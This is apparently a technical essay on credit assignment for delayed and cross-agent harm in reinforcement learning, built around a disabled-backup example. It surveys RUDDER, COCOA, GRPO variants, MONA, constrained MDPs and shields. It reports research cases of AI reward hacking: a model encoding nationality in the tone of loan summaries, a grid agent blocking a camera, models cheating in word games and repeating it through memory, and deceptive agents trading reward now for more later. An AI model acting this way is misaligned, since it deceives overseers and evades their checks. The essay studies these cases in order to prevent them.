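$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbb{1}[s_t = s], \qquad v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s).$$

With a trace parameter $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on A's decision after 200 steps is $0.9405^{200}$, or about 0.000005. A harmless status check five steps before the loss has a weight of 0.74. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of all methods that use closeness in time as a stand-in for causation, because they reinforce whatever happened just before the outcome.

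### Delay, rare triggers and irrelevant actions

Long delay is only one of three difficulties, and each can occur without the others.

Rare triggers are a problem even when the delay is short. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone deletes the volume after A switches off the backup. The return from switching it off is then +1 in 98% of runs and −99 in the rest, which averages $1 - 2 = -1$. There is a 36% chance that a batch of 50 such runs contains no loss, and training on such a batch will strengthen the habit. The standard deviation of the return is 14, so it takes about 800 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.5, which is just precise enough to show that the average is below zero.

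Irrelevant actions also add noise. If the agent completes 1,000 unrelated tasks in each run, and each task's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the number of runs needed rises from about 800 to about 4,800.

Pignatelli and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse delayed rewards with sparse ones. A delayed outcome can follow an action reliably, while in a sparse problem few actions affect the outcome. They also distinguish credit assignment from exploration, which must produce an outcome before any method can assign credit for it.

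To compare the remedies that follow, suppose A switches off the backup in half of its training runs, and B deletes the volume in 10% of runs regardless of what A did. Without discounting, switching off the backup is worth $1 - 10 = -9$ on average, and leaving it on is worth 0. The average over both is $-4.5$, so the advantage of switching it off is $-9 - (-4.5) = -4.5$. An accurate method should arrive at that figure, and better methods should need fewer runs to do so.

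### RUDDER: moving the loss to where it became predictable

RUDDER, from 2018, trains a separate network to predict the final return from the beginning of an episode up to each step. It then replaces the original rewards with the changes in that prediction:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \hat{G}_t - \hat{G}_{t-1}.$$

These changes add up to the original return, after a final correction for prediction errors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards within an episode in this way leaves the best policies unchanged. If the predictions are perfect, no delayed rewards remain, and the agent can learn an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards for that action.

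In the backup example, a perfect predictor predicts −4.5 at the start and −9 once A switches off the backup. A immediately receives the change of −4.5, even in runs where nobody deletes anything. If B deletes the volume, the prediction falls by another 90.

The network reads the whole sequence, so its prediction can take A's command into account even if later states look normal. If later states do reveal the missing backup, the prediction may depend on them instead of on the command that caused them. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network only the differences between consecutive steps.

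One of the experiments nearly reverses A's choice. An agent in a grid can walk to a time bomb and defuse it, which earns a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode with a probability of one half. The agent loses a little reward for each step towards the bomb and gains a little for each step away. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than every other method tested, at every delay, and its lead grew as the delay lengthened. The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. Adding RUDDER to a standard method raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23, with only three random seeds per game. It did improve scores on four games selected for their delayed rewards.

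The predictor needs many complete episodes, including some with losses. A small version in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training only after it has collected more than 256 episodes with at least two different returns. Returns of 0 and 1 would be enough, so the predictor could begin by learning that switching off backups is good. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network has trouble with very long sequences, and they cut Atari games into chunks of 500 frames. If A's episode were cut this way, the network could not assign A any of the loss from a chunk that contained the loss but not A's command.

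### Hindsight credit assignment: looking back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work out how much more likely it makes each earlier action. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, and $h(a \mid x, y)$ the probability that it took $a$, given that it later reached state $y$. By Bayes' rule,

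$$\frac{h(a \mid x, y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{reach } y \mid x, a)}{P(\text{reach } y \mid x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to reaching $y$. The method multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1, so rewards that the action did not affect contribute nothing, however recent they are.

In the example, A had switched off the backup before every loss, so $h = 1$, $\pi = 0.5$ and the ratio is 2. Switching off the backup therefore receives the full −100. Leaving it on has a ratio of 0 and receives +100 from the same run, even though A did not take that action. If A had listed some files first, that action would have a ratio of 1 and receive nothing. Learning from one run about actions the agent did not take is useful when losses are rare.

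The experiments include a task in which the first choice decides whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look alike. Agents using temporal-difference estimates failed to learn the task. Monte Carlo estimates worked but got worse as noise increased, and the hindsight method was the most robust. The episodes were only a few steps long, so the task tests hidden state and noise but hardly tests long delays.

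A second version uses the final return in place of a later state. It requires every action to have some chance of producing every return. That condition fails here because leaving the backup on can never lead to a return of −99. If we apply the formula anyway, it gives leaving the backup on an advantage of 0, when the true advantage is +4.5. Estimating the ratio also raises practical problems, which *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) aims to reduce.

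A network has to learn $h$ by predicting A's earlier action from the later state, so it can learn what a loss implies about that action only from runs that contain a loss.

### Counterfactual credit assignment: removing luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) illustrates its approach with Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes. If we know afterwards how good Megan was, we can compare the result with what a team with Megan would normally achieve, so Alice's play no longer gets credit for the win.

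The method learns a summary $\Phi_t$ of what happened later and uses it to adjust the expected return. The action's credit in one run is

$$G_t - v(s_t, \Phi_t).$$

The summary must help predict the return but contain no information about the action. To enforce this, a second network predicts the action from the summary, and training penalizes the summary whenever the prediction is correct.

B's deletion can go in the summary because, in this example, it does not depend on A. When B deletes the volume, the expected return is −49.5, halfway between −99 and 0. A receives −49.5 if it switched the backup off and +49.5 if it left the backup on. A therefore also learns from deletions that the company recovers from, much as safety engineers learn from near misses, and this roughly doubles the number of informative runs.

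If the summary included the missing backup, the expected return would be −99 whenever the data were lost, and A would receive nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent would treat every outcome as luck. The same could happen if A's action influenced B, for example if a full disk prompted someone to order a clean-up.

The main test of counterfactual credit assignment requires an agent to pick up a key, collect apples in another room, and then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. Picking up the key earns no immediate reward. When each apple was worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, a standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while counterfactual credit assignment learned the task quickly. The standard method also solved the task when the apples always had the same value. The advantage therefore came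 from removing noise, which matters most on a server where many unrelated things happen.

This is what one run would add to the estimated advantage of switching off the backup:

| Method | Run with a loss | Run without a loss | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus the average return | −94.5 | +5.5 | Complete episodes |
| RUDDER with a perfect predictor | −4.5 | −4.5 | Many complete episodes, some with losses |
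| Hindsight credit assignment | −99.5 | +0.5 | Losses, and A's choice before each one |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | −49.5 | +0.5 | Later events that A did not influence |

Each row averages −4.5 over the runs its method uses. Three of the four methods use only the runs in which A switched the backup off. Hindsight credit assignment also uses the runs in which A left it on.

### COCOA: crediting rewards instead of states

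The table leaves out everything else that happens on the server. Suppose the agent also completes 300 unrelated tasks worth 1 each, and every later state records whether the backup is running, and so reveals what A did. In runs where A switched off the backup, hindsight credit assignment gives that action a ratio of 2 for all 300 rewards, which adds 300 to its credit. In the other runs, it subtracts 300. These errors cancel on average, but each is far larger than the true effect of −4.5.

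Meulemans and colleagues identified this problem and proposed COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis) as a solution. It conditions on the reward, or on features of whatever produced the reward, instead of the full state:

$$w(s, a, u) = \frac{p(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1,$$

where $u$ describes the rewarding outcome. For the lost data, $w$ is +1 for switching off the backup and −1 for leaving it on. For an unrelated task $w$ is 0, because completing the task says nothing about what A did earlier.

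A simpler key-and-door task had 100 steps between the key and the door. Given the exact coefficients, COCOA learned to pick up the key almost immediately, while hindsight credit assignment did barely better than a basic method that uses the whole return. COCOA kept its lead when networks had to learn the coefficients. As the number of steps grew, its performance stayed fairly stable while the other methods got worse.

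The version that uses only the size of the reward can confuse different outcomes of equal size. For example, it could not distinguish the lost data from an unrelated outage that also cost the company 100. The version that uses features avoids this. Both versions must learn their coefficients from runs of the current policy, and the reward-based version can learn only from steps where a reward or loss occurs.

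The problem is not fully solved. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small task in which the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. They report that none of the earlier methods they tested, including RUDDER and COCOA, credited both actions correctly. Their own method did, by simulating runs with some actions replaced and using Shapley values to divide the resulting difference among the actions. However, they designed the task to show this strength and tested the method only in small artificial environments. For language-model agents, the information needed to assign credit may not exist at all. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) proves that text records alone can be insufficient to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative.

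### Why harm is harder to learn from than reward

Once an agent finds a reward, training makes the successful actions more likely, which tends to produce more examples of success and better estimates of credit. When an action causes harm, training makes it less likely, which leaves fewer examples of the harm to learn from. If A learns to switch off the backup in 1% of runs and B deletes the volume in 10%, only one run in 1,000 ends in a loss. A network that has to keep learning from A's current behaviour will then have almost no examples of why the action was bad. RUDDER partly avoids this by storing episodes with surprising returns and replaying them more often.

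Developers cannot let an agent destroy thousands of databases to learn which actions cause harm, although they can let it try thousands of ways to earn a reward. If the event that triggers a loss has a 2% chance of occurring in each run, the 800 runs needed to show that switching off the backup is a bad idea would include about 16 losses. Even RUDDER's exploration phase steers away from actions with low estimated values, which is sensible when looking for rewards but avoids the examples of harm needed here. Limiting expected harm would not remove the difficulty, because training would still have to estimate that harm.

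Developers can train the agent in a simulator, where no real data are lost and rare triggers can be made common. Suppose the real chance of a deletion is 2% and the developer raises it to 50% in the simulator. Training can correct for the change by giving runs with a deletion a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ and the others a weight of 1.96. This reduces the number of runs needed for the estimate from about 800 to about 35. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite this technique, importance sampling, as an inspiration for their method. However, the developer has to know roughly how often deletions really happen. If the true rate is 0.5%, switching off the backup is worth +0.5 on average, and an agent trained for 2% will be too cautious.

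The developer also has to anticipate the events that trigger the harm and include them in the simulator. Without volume deletions or disk faults, switching off the backup earns +1 in every run, and every method in the table will correctly rate it as a good action in that environment. Better credit assignment cannot fix this, because it can only divide up outcomes that occur in training.

Training can also diverge when returns are negative. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers this problem in an appendix, with tests on a version of the Atari game Breakout that deducts 5 points for dropping the ball. A method that works well for rewards therefore needs separate testing on losses.

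### Credit and blame

The advantage is useful for improving a policy during training, but it can be a poor guide to responsibility because it compares an action with what the agent usually does. If A switches off the backup in half of its runs, the advantage of doing so is −4.5. If A does it in 99% of runs, the advantage is only −0.09, and if A always does it, the advantage is 0. The expected harm of the action is the same in all three cases, and few people would excuse it because A does it habitually. Li and colleagues let the developer choose a different baseline, but during training they also compare the agent with its own policy.

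The split between A and B is no better as a measure of fault. RUDDER assigns 4.5 to A's action and 90 to B's deletion because most of the rise in predicted loss came with the deletion. If B deleted the volume in 90% of runs instead of 10%, RUDDER would assign 44.5 to A's action and 10 to the deletion, even though both agents would have done the same things in the run that lost the data.

A's credit also depends on how well others do their jobs. If B deletes the volume in 10% of runs and C switches the backup on again nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 1, which cancels A's gain. Training would then not discourage A from switching off backups, and the safety of the company's data would depend on C continuing to answer its alerts.

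## What if the harm comes after the episode ends or through another agent?

The methods for delayed credit assumed that A's action and the loss of the database happened in the same episode. In practice, A's episode would end once the disk had free space, and the loss would come weeks later, while B was working on a different task. Training adds up rewards only until the episode's last step, so A's return is 1 whether or not the company later loses its data. Raising the discount factor to 1 does not change this.

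*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, describes a minimal version of the problem. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. Training that scores each episode separately favours pressing the button. The agent loses the 10 points in the next episode whatever it does there, so the loss never counts against the button press.

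### One score for a whole run

Developers often train language-model agents with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point.
2. A checker gives each run $i$ a single score $R_i$, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Training compares each score with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the run's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
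4. Everything the agent wrote during the run receives that same advantage, and becomes more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose A attempts the disk task eight times. It switches off the backup in four runs, deletes temporary files in two and frees no space in the other two. The six successful runs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two failures get −1.73. Training therefore reinforces switching off the backup as much as deleting temporary files or running any other harmless command in the successful runs.

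Much of this credit is misplaced even in ordinary tasks. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined early training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. About 65% of the steps in successful runs made no progress towards the goal, while 22% of the steps in failed runs made some.

Extending A's episode to include the loss would help less than one might expect, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks large losses. Suppose A switches off the backup in four of eight runs, and leaving it on scores 0. If no loss occurs, those four runs each get an advantage of +1. If one of them ends in a loss, its score is −99 but its advantage is only −2.65, and the other three still get +0.40. On average, training makes A more likely to switch off the backup as long as the chance of a loss in each such run is below about 25%, although doing so is worthwhile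 for the company only below 1%. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in Zhang's survey, subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, which restores the 1% threshold.

B's deletion is easier to correct because the loss is immediate. If B's score includes the lost data, runs in which B deletes the volume score worse than its other runs from the same starting point, so GRPO trains B to leave the volume alone. The backup was already missing at that starting point, so it affects all the runs equally, and comparing their scores does not penalize whoever caused it to be missing.

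### Credit for individual steps

Several newer methods add a separate score for each step. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the older idea of asking how much more likely an outcome makes each earlier action. Their method, HCAPO, does the following after each run:

1. It adds the final result to the model's prompt and has the model recompute the probability of each action it took.
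2. It divides each probability by the run's average to get a weight $\rho_t$.
3. It multiplies the discounted final reward by $\rho_t$, so that actions which look more useful in hindsight receive more credit.
4. It compares these figures across the group and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. In successful runs, it drops any correction that would lower a step's credit.

Tan and colleagues report that the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The WebShop gain is doubtful because they took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper, and Cheng and colleagues reached 75.0% there using GRPO with the same model.

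HCAPO would probably give A more credit for switching off the backup, because the action looks like a useful step once the final result, a free disk, is known. Even if the model rated the action poorly, the fourth stage would discard that rating because the run succeeded. This rule protects useful steps from noisy estimates, but it also protects harmful steps in runs that looked successful at the time.

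*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) compares each action's probability with and without knowledge of the result, which is closer to the original theory. It reports success rates of 97.7% on ALFWorld and 82.3% on WebShop. It keeps the rule about successful runs and describes its weights as measuring relevance rather than causal contribution. In a run that scores 0, the weights multiply zero at every step, so they cannot show which step was at fault.

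Cheng and colleagues' own method, GraphGPO, looks for progress towards the goal:

1. It merges a group's runs into one graph, in which identical states become a single point and each action is a link between points.
2. It finds the lowest cost $d(s)$ of getting from each state $s$ to success along any recorded links.
3. It gives an action that leads to state $s'$ a reward of $\omega^{d(s')+c}$, where $c$ is the action's cost and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1.
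4. It compares this reward with those of other actions taken from the same state, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

A good step in a failed run can now receive credit if another run reached the goal from the same point. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 83.3% under GRPO to 95.3%, and on WebShop it rose from 75.0% to 80.3%.

In the backup example, GraphGPO would make matters worse because it favours the shortcut, whereas GRPO treated the two approaches equally. Suppose switching off the backup frees enough space in one command and cleaning up temporary files takes five. If each command has a cost of 1 and $\omega = 0.9$, switching off the backup earns 0.9 and the first clean-up command earns $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A developer could give the shortcut a high cost $c$, but would first need to recognize the danger. If A's observations show only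 disk space, the graph would also represent servers with and without a backup as the same state.

*TIGPO* (2026) keeps the graph from one round of training to the next, but only for repeated attempts at the same task, so it would not connect A's task with B's. The delays in these benchmarks are also short, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi capped episodes at 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

### Fair comparisons across sessions

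*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent whose episodes span many sessions. The agent reads a long series of conversations and keeps notes, which a second model later uses to answer questions. The notes are a persistent environment, and they cause a problem for GRPO, which scores runs by comparing them with each other. Once two runs have kept different notes, they no longer face the same situation. A good decision in session 10 can look bad because the agent deleted something useful in session 3.

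Memory-R2 compares runs in two ways. For the global comparison, the agent completes several runs through all the sessions and answers questions at the end. Each session is scored on the questions whose evidence lies in that session. For the local comparison, Memory-R2 picks some sessions at random, restores one run's notes to their state just before each chosen session, and re-runs only that session several times. All the attempts at a session start from the same notes, so earlier decisions cannot explain differences between them.

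Yan and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their words overlapped with the correct ones. The combined method scored 49.7, compared with 46.6 for plain GRPO, and the share of necessary evidence missing from the notes fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. Gradually lengthening the training episodes from 8 sessions to 32 had a much larger effect, since the score fell to 24.1 without it.

The local comparison would test A's options fairly, because every attempt would start from the same server. But Memory-R2 scores those attempts as soon as the session ends, before the missing backup has caused any harm. The global comparison covers later sessions, but it relies on labels marking which session contains the evidence for each question. Nobody has such labels for a lost database, and producing them would require solving the attribution problem first.

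The global rule can also penalize the wrong session. If the agent records a fact correctly in session 3 and deletes it in session 20, a later wrong answer about that fact lowers the score of session 3. The deletion doesn't lower session 20's score, because that session is scored only on questions about its own content.

Other memory methods assign credit only for results on the current task. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train a small controller that decides when an agent should retrieve, merge or forget its notes. They acknowledge that maintenance may help later tasks without receiving credit for it. By the same logic, the controller isn't penalized for forgetting a note that only a later task needs. With one language model, the controller still raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points over the memory system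 it was built on, so credit within a task is useful when most effects are immediate.

Memory can also spread a bad habit without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models a series of ten word games with a hidden solution they could find, and let them keep their memory between games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, which is unsurprising because it could remember how. But if training scored each game separately, the first game's score would not reflect the cheating it led to in later games.

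### Credit across agents

Researchers faced the problem of dividing credit among agents long before language models. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards*, which compare the team's actual result with its result if one agent had taken a default action:

$$D_i = G(a_1, \ldots, a_n) - G(a_1, \ldots, \bar{a}_i, \ldots, a_n).$$

Here $G$ is the team's result and $\bar{a}_i$ is agent $i$'s default action. In the backup example, this assigns each agent its marginal contribution. A, B and C would each get about 100, but A and A2 would each get zero if both had stopped the backups.

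COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the default action with an average over what the agent might have done:

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\bigr).$$

Here $Q$ is a learned estimate of the team's future return, $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy and $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' actions at that moment. If A switches off the backup half the time, B deletes the volume in 10% of runs and $Q$ is accurate, then switching off the backup gets the correct advantage of −4.5. COMA therefore separates A's contribution from those of agents acting at the same time, but the episode still has to be long enough to include a loss that comes weeks later, and $Q$ has to predict that loss.

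Work on teams of language models is at an early stage, and only 4 of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey are for several agents. Two methods in the survey, C3 and CCPO, estimate an agent's contribution by leaving out its turn and measuring how the team's result changes. Zhang points out that this estimate depends on how everyone behaves afterwards. If B never deletes anything, leaving out A's turn makes no difference to the data, and A's action appears harmless.

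### Penalizing only the trigger

The easiest response to the loss is to penalize B, because the loss occurs during B's episode. Suppose that before training, A switches off the backup on half of the company's servers, B deletes the volume on 10%, and disk faults destroy it on another 2%. With the penalty, B learns to leave volumes alone, but A still gets a reward of 1 for each backup it switches off, so it learns to switch off the backup on every server.

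| | Servers without a backup | Volumes destroyed | Average loss per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 12% | 6 |
| After penalizing only B | 100% | 2% | 2 |
| After a new agent replaces B | 100% | 12% | 12 |
| After penalizing both A and B | 0% | 2% | 0 |

Twice as many servers would have no backup after the training, but a developer who tracks only losses would see a two-thirds drop and conclude that the training had worked. If the company then replaced B with an agent that lacked this training, losses would rise to twice their original level.

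Memory-R2 provides some evidence that training only the later agent leaves earlier mistakes in place. One language model plays two roles, an extractor that picks out facts and a manager that stores them. When Yan and colleagues trained only the manager, 16.1% of the necessary evidence was missing from the notes, compared with 6.7% when they trained both. A manager cannot store a fact that the extractor has missed. But training only the extractor left 56.5% missing, so correcting the earlier agent alone isn't a general solution either.

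### The case for short horizons

A's episode could be lengthened to include the later harm, but in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that learning from distant rewards has its own danger. The agent also learns to prepare for those rewards, perhaps in ways that its overseers don't understand. This can lead to *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. An enabling action and a trigger also cause harm only in combination, but here the agent benefits from the combination, so training can teach it to create the hazard deliberately.

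Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how the action will affect the future. No later reward counts towards the action. The agent can still learn far-sighted behaviour, but only when the overseer can see in advance why it would help.

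Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was scored on those tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but very simple tests. It scored well on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.
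- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, while the MONA agent's decisions did not depend on it.
- An agent in a grid had to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see the box and end the episode. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box and stopped.

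In the loan experiment, the agent also received a penalty for mentioning nationality. The researchers once accidentally reversed this penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. The penalty therefore probably did not cause the hiding. However, the later reward for the loan decision gave the agent a reason to pass the information on.

The first two experiments had only two steps per episode and the third is a toy problem, so they show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence of its effect over weeks of server maintenance. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast in the camera experiment using the original team's released results. Agents cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model, the best version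 still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The training runs were very short, so the low figure may mostly reflect a lack of training.

MONA's protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The agent again learned to convey applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. If an overseer waited to see whether the company lost its data before rating A's action, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

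### What the overseer has to foresee

Suppose an overseer thinks that switching off the backup creates a 5% chance of losing the data. The approval is then −5, and A's total is $1 - 5 = -4$. A can learn this on the first day, without any database being lost. The overseer only needs to know that databases without backups sometimes get lost, and doesn't have to foresee B's deletion.

But if the overseer sees only that A disabled a job and freed some space, it may well approve. A then earns a high reward for a single harmful action, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA must be combined with other methods for such cases. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer can understand in advance, so they advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, when they thought the possible harm was limited. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened the case for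 thinking the harm is limited.

The button example shows why it is hard to decide whether to use long-run credit. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, the desired agent reliably presses the button, because an agent deceiving its trainers would also give up reward now for more later. The owner of the database, however, wants an agent that refuses a gain of 1 today to avoid a loss of 100 next month. Training an agent to care about later episodes encourages both this restraint and deception. Short episodes do not guarantee that an agent will press the button. The essay describes an agent that wants only immediate reward but refuses to press, because it expects earlier versions of itself to reason the same way and spare it the loss of 10 points.

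For hazards that people already recognize, such as a missing backup, an immediate penalty is better than a longer episode because it teaches A faster and gives A no reason to plan weeks ahead. Evidence about unrecognized hazards has to come from actual losses or realistic simulations. People can study that evidence and change what the overseer approves, instead of feeding each loss directly into A's training. This is slower, and some accidents will happen again before anyone understands them, but A learns only long-term lessons that somebody has checked.

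## How can a safety rule cover harm that has not happened yet?

An overseer can penalize a known hazard during training, but a deployed agent also needs limits that hold where its training was poor. A safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen, or must stay true, over a whole trajectory. Writing one for the backup example is difficult because no harm occurs while A is working, so the specification has to refer either to later events or to the hazard itself.

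### Limits on expected cost

The usual starting point is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps harm separate from reward. Each action has a reward $R$ and a cost $C$, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a limit $d$. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, write this as

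$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $T$ is the last step that counts.

A large reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a limit. Suppose switching off the backup carries a 10% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 10. If the freed disk space were worth 20, an agent that added up gains and losses would switch the backup off, but an agent whose expected loss may not exceed 1 would have to leave it on.

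This works only if $T$ comes after the loss and late costs count in full. Many algorithms discount costs the same way they discount rewards, so a loss that comes late enough stays within the limit, and A may still switch off the backup.

A limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state avoids this problem. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the limit is

$$P_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

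A loss on day 90 now counts as much as a loss on day 1. But if there is a 1% chance each month of losing the data whatever the agents do, the chance of losing it at some point reaches 70% after ten years and keeps rising. The limit must therefore cover either a fixed period or only the risk that the agent adds.

The choice of $U$, the set of unsafe states, matters even more. If $U$ contains only states in which the data are gone, the company must estimate how often other agents delete volumes to check A's action. If $U$ also contains every state in which a live database has no usable copy, A's action leads to an unsafe state as soon as the old backups expire, whatever B does. The company can then limit the hazard without predicting whether another agent will delete the volume.

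### Two rules for one backup

Temporal logic can express such requirements exactly. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually". Here are two rules that would each have prevented the loss:

$$G(\text{backup off} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{delete}), \qquad G(\text{switch off} \rightarrow F_{\le N}\,\text{restore}).$$

The deletion rule and the restoration rule place the obligation on different agents. The deletion rule forbids deleting anything while the backup is off, so A may switch off the backup and leave, but B must not delete anything until it is on again. The restoration rule requires the backup to be on again within $N$ steps of being switched off, so A must turn it back on, but B may delete what it likes in the meantime.

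| What happens after A switches off the backup | Deletion rule | Restoration rule |
|---|---|---|
| B deletes the volume weeks later | B breaks it | A breaks it |
| A disk fault destroys the volume weeks later | Nobody breaks it | A breaks it |
| Nothing happens to the volume | Nobody breaks it | A breaks it |
| B deletes the volume at once, and A restores the job on time | B breaks it | Nobody breaks it |

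The restoration rule covers triggers that no agent controls, but it leaves a gap of up to $N$ steps. If the chance of a trigger is 1% a day, a backup that stays off for 30 days leads to a loss 26% of the time, and a one-day deadline reduces that to 1%. The company could reasonably adopt both rules and add a third that requires C to answer alerts.

Both rules should refer to a usable copy of the data rather than a backup setting, because GitLab's backup job was switched on but failing. They should also apply to each volume separately. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) has a similar requirement for a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations, where authority to launch for one casualty does not cover another.

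The restoration rule also needs a deadline. Without one, nobody could show that A had broken the rule, because A might still restore the backup later. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, check open-ended duties when the agent's session ends. Their system, ContrAgent, reminds the agent of any unfinished duty and records a violation if the agent still doesn't perform it. This would suit A, which could restore the backup before leaving. A deadline in steps would work less well, because ContrAgent's temporal operators count the agent's own actions, and a deadline A had not reached when it finished would never arrive.

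A deadline several days away therefore needs a timer that keeps running after A has gone. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that comes close to this. It can attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of security. The system registers the duty and its deadline before the agent receives the result of the installation, and escalates the matter if the agent misses the deadline. It cannot guarantee that anyone performs the duty, and if the escalation went to C, the company would still have its original problem.

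### How a shield enforces a rule

A *shield* is software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect and blocks those that would break a rule. ContrAgent works in this way:

1. A language model or a person writes the rule as a formula over facts that software can check, such as which tool the agent called and with what arguments. People review the formulas.
2. ContrAgent turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose current state records what matters about the past. For the deletion rule, two states are enough, one for "backup on" and one for "backup off".
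3. Before each tool call, ContrAgent works out which state the call would lead to.
4. If the call would break the rule for good, ContrAgent blocks it, substitutes a safe action or asks a human. It also tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

The shield can enforce the deletion rule by checking only whether a backup exists and what B is about to do, but enforcing the restoration rule requires a model of what could happen later. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, computed them by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. Their shield allows an action only if the agent can still keep the rule afterwards, whatever the modelled environment does.

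Suppose A has ten steps in which to turn the backup back on, and doing so takes three. The shield can let A act freely for seven steps, but must then block everything except turning the backup back on. If the disk might fill up in the meantime and prevent the backup from running, the shield should not let A switch the backup off at all. The shield can detect this risk only if its model includes disk space.

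A shield can also choose only among actions that an agent is about to take. It could stop B's deletion, but it could not make A come back weeks later or make C answer an alert.

### Results with language-model agents

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedures permit some of the requests and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the average results were:

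| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

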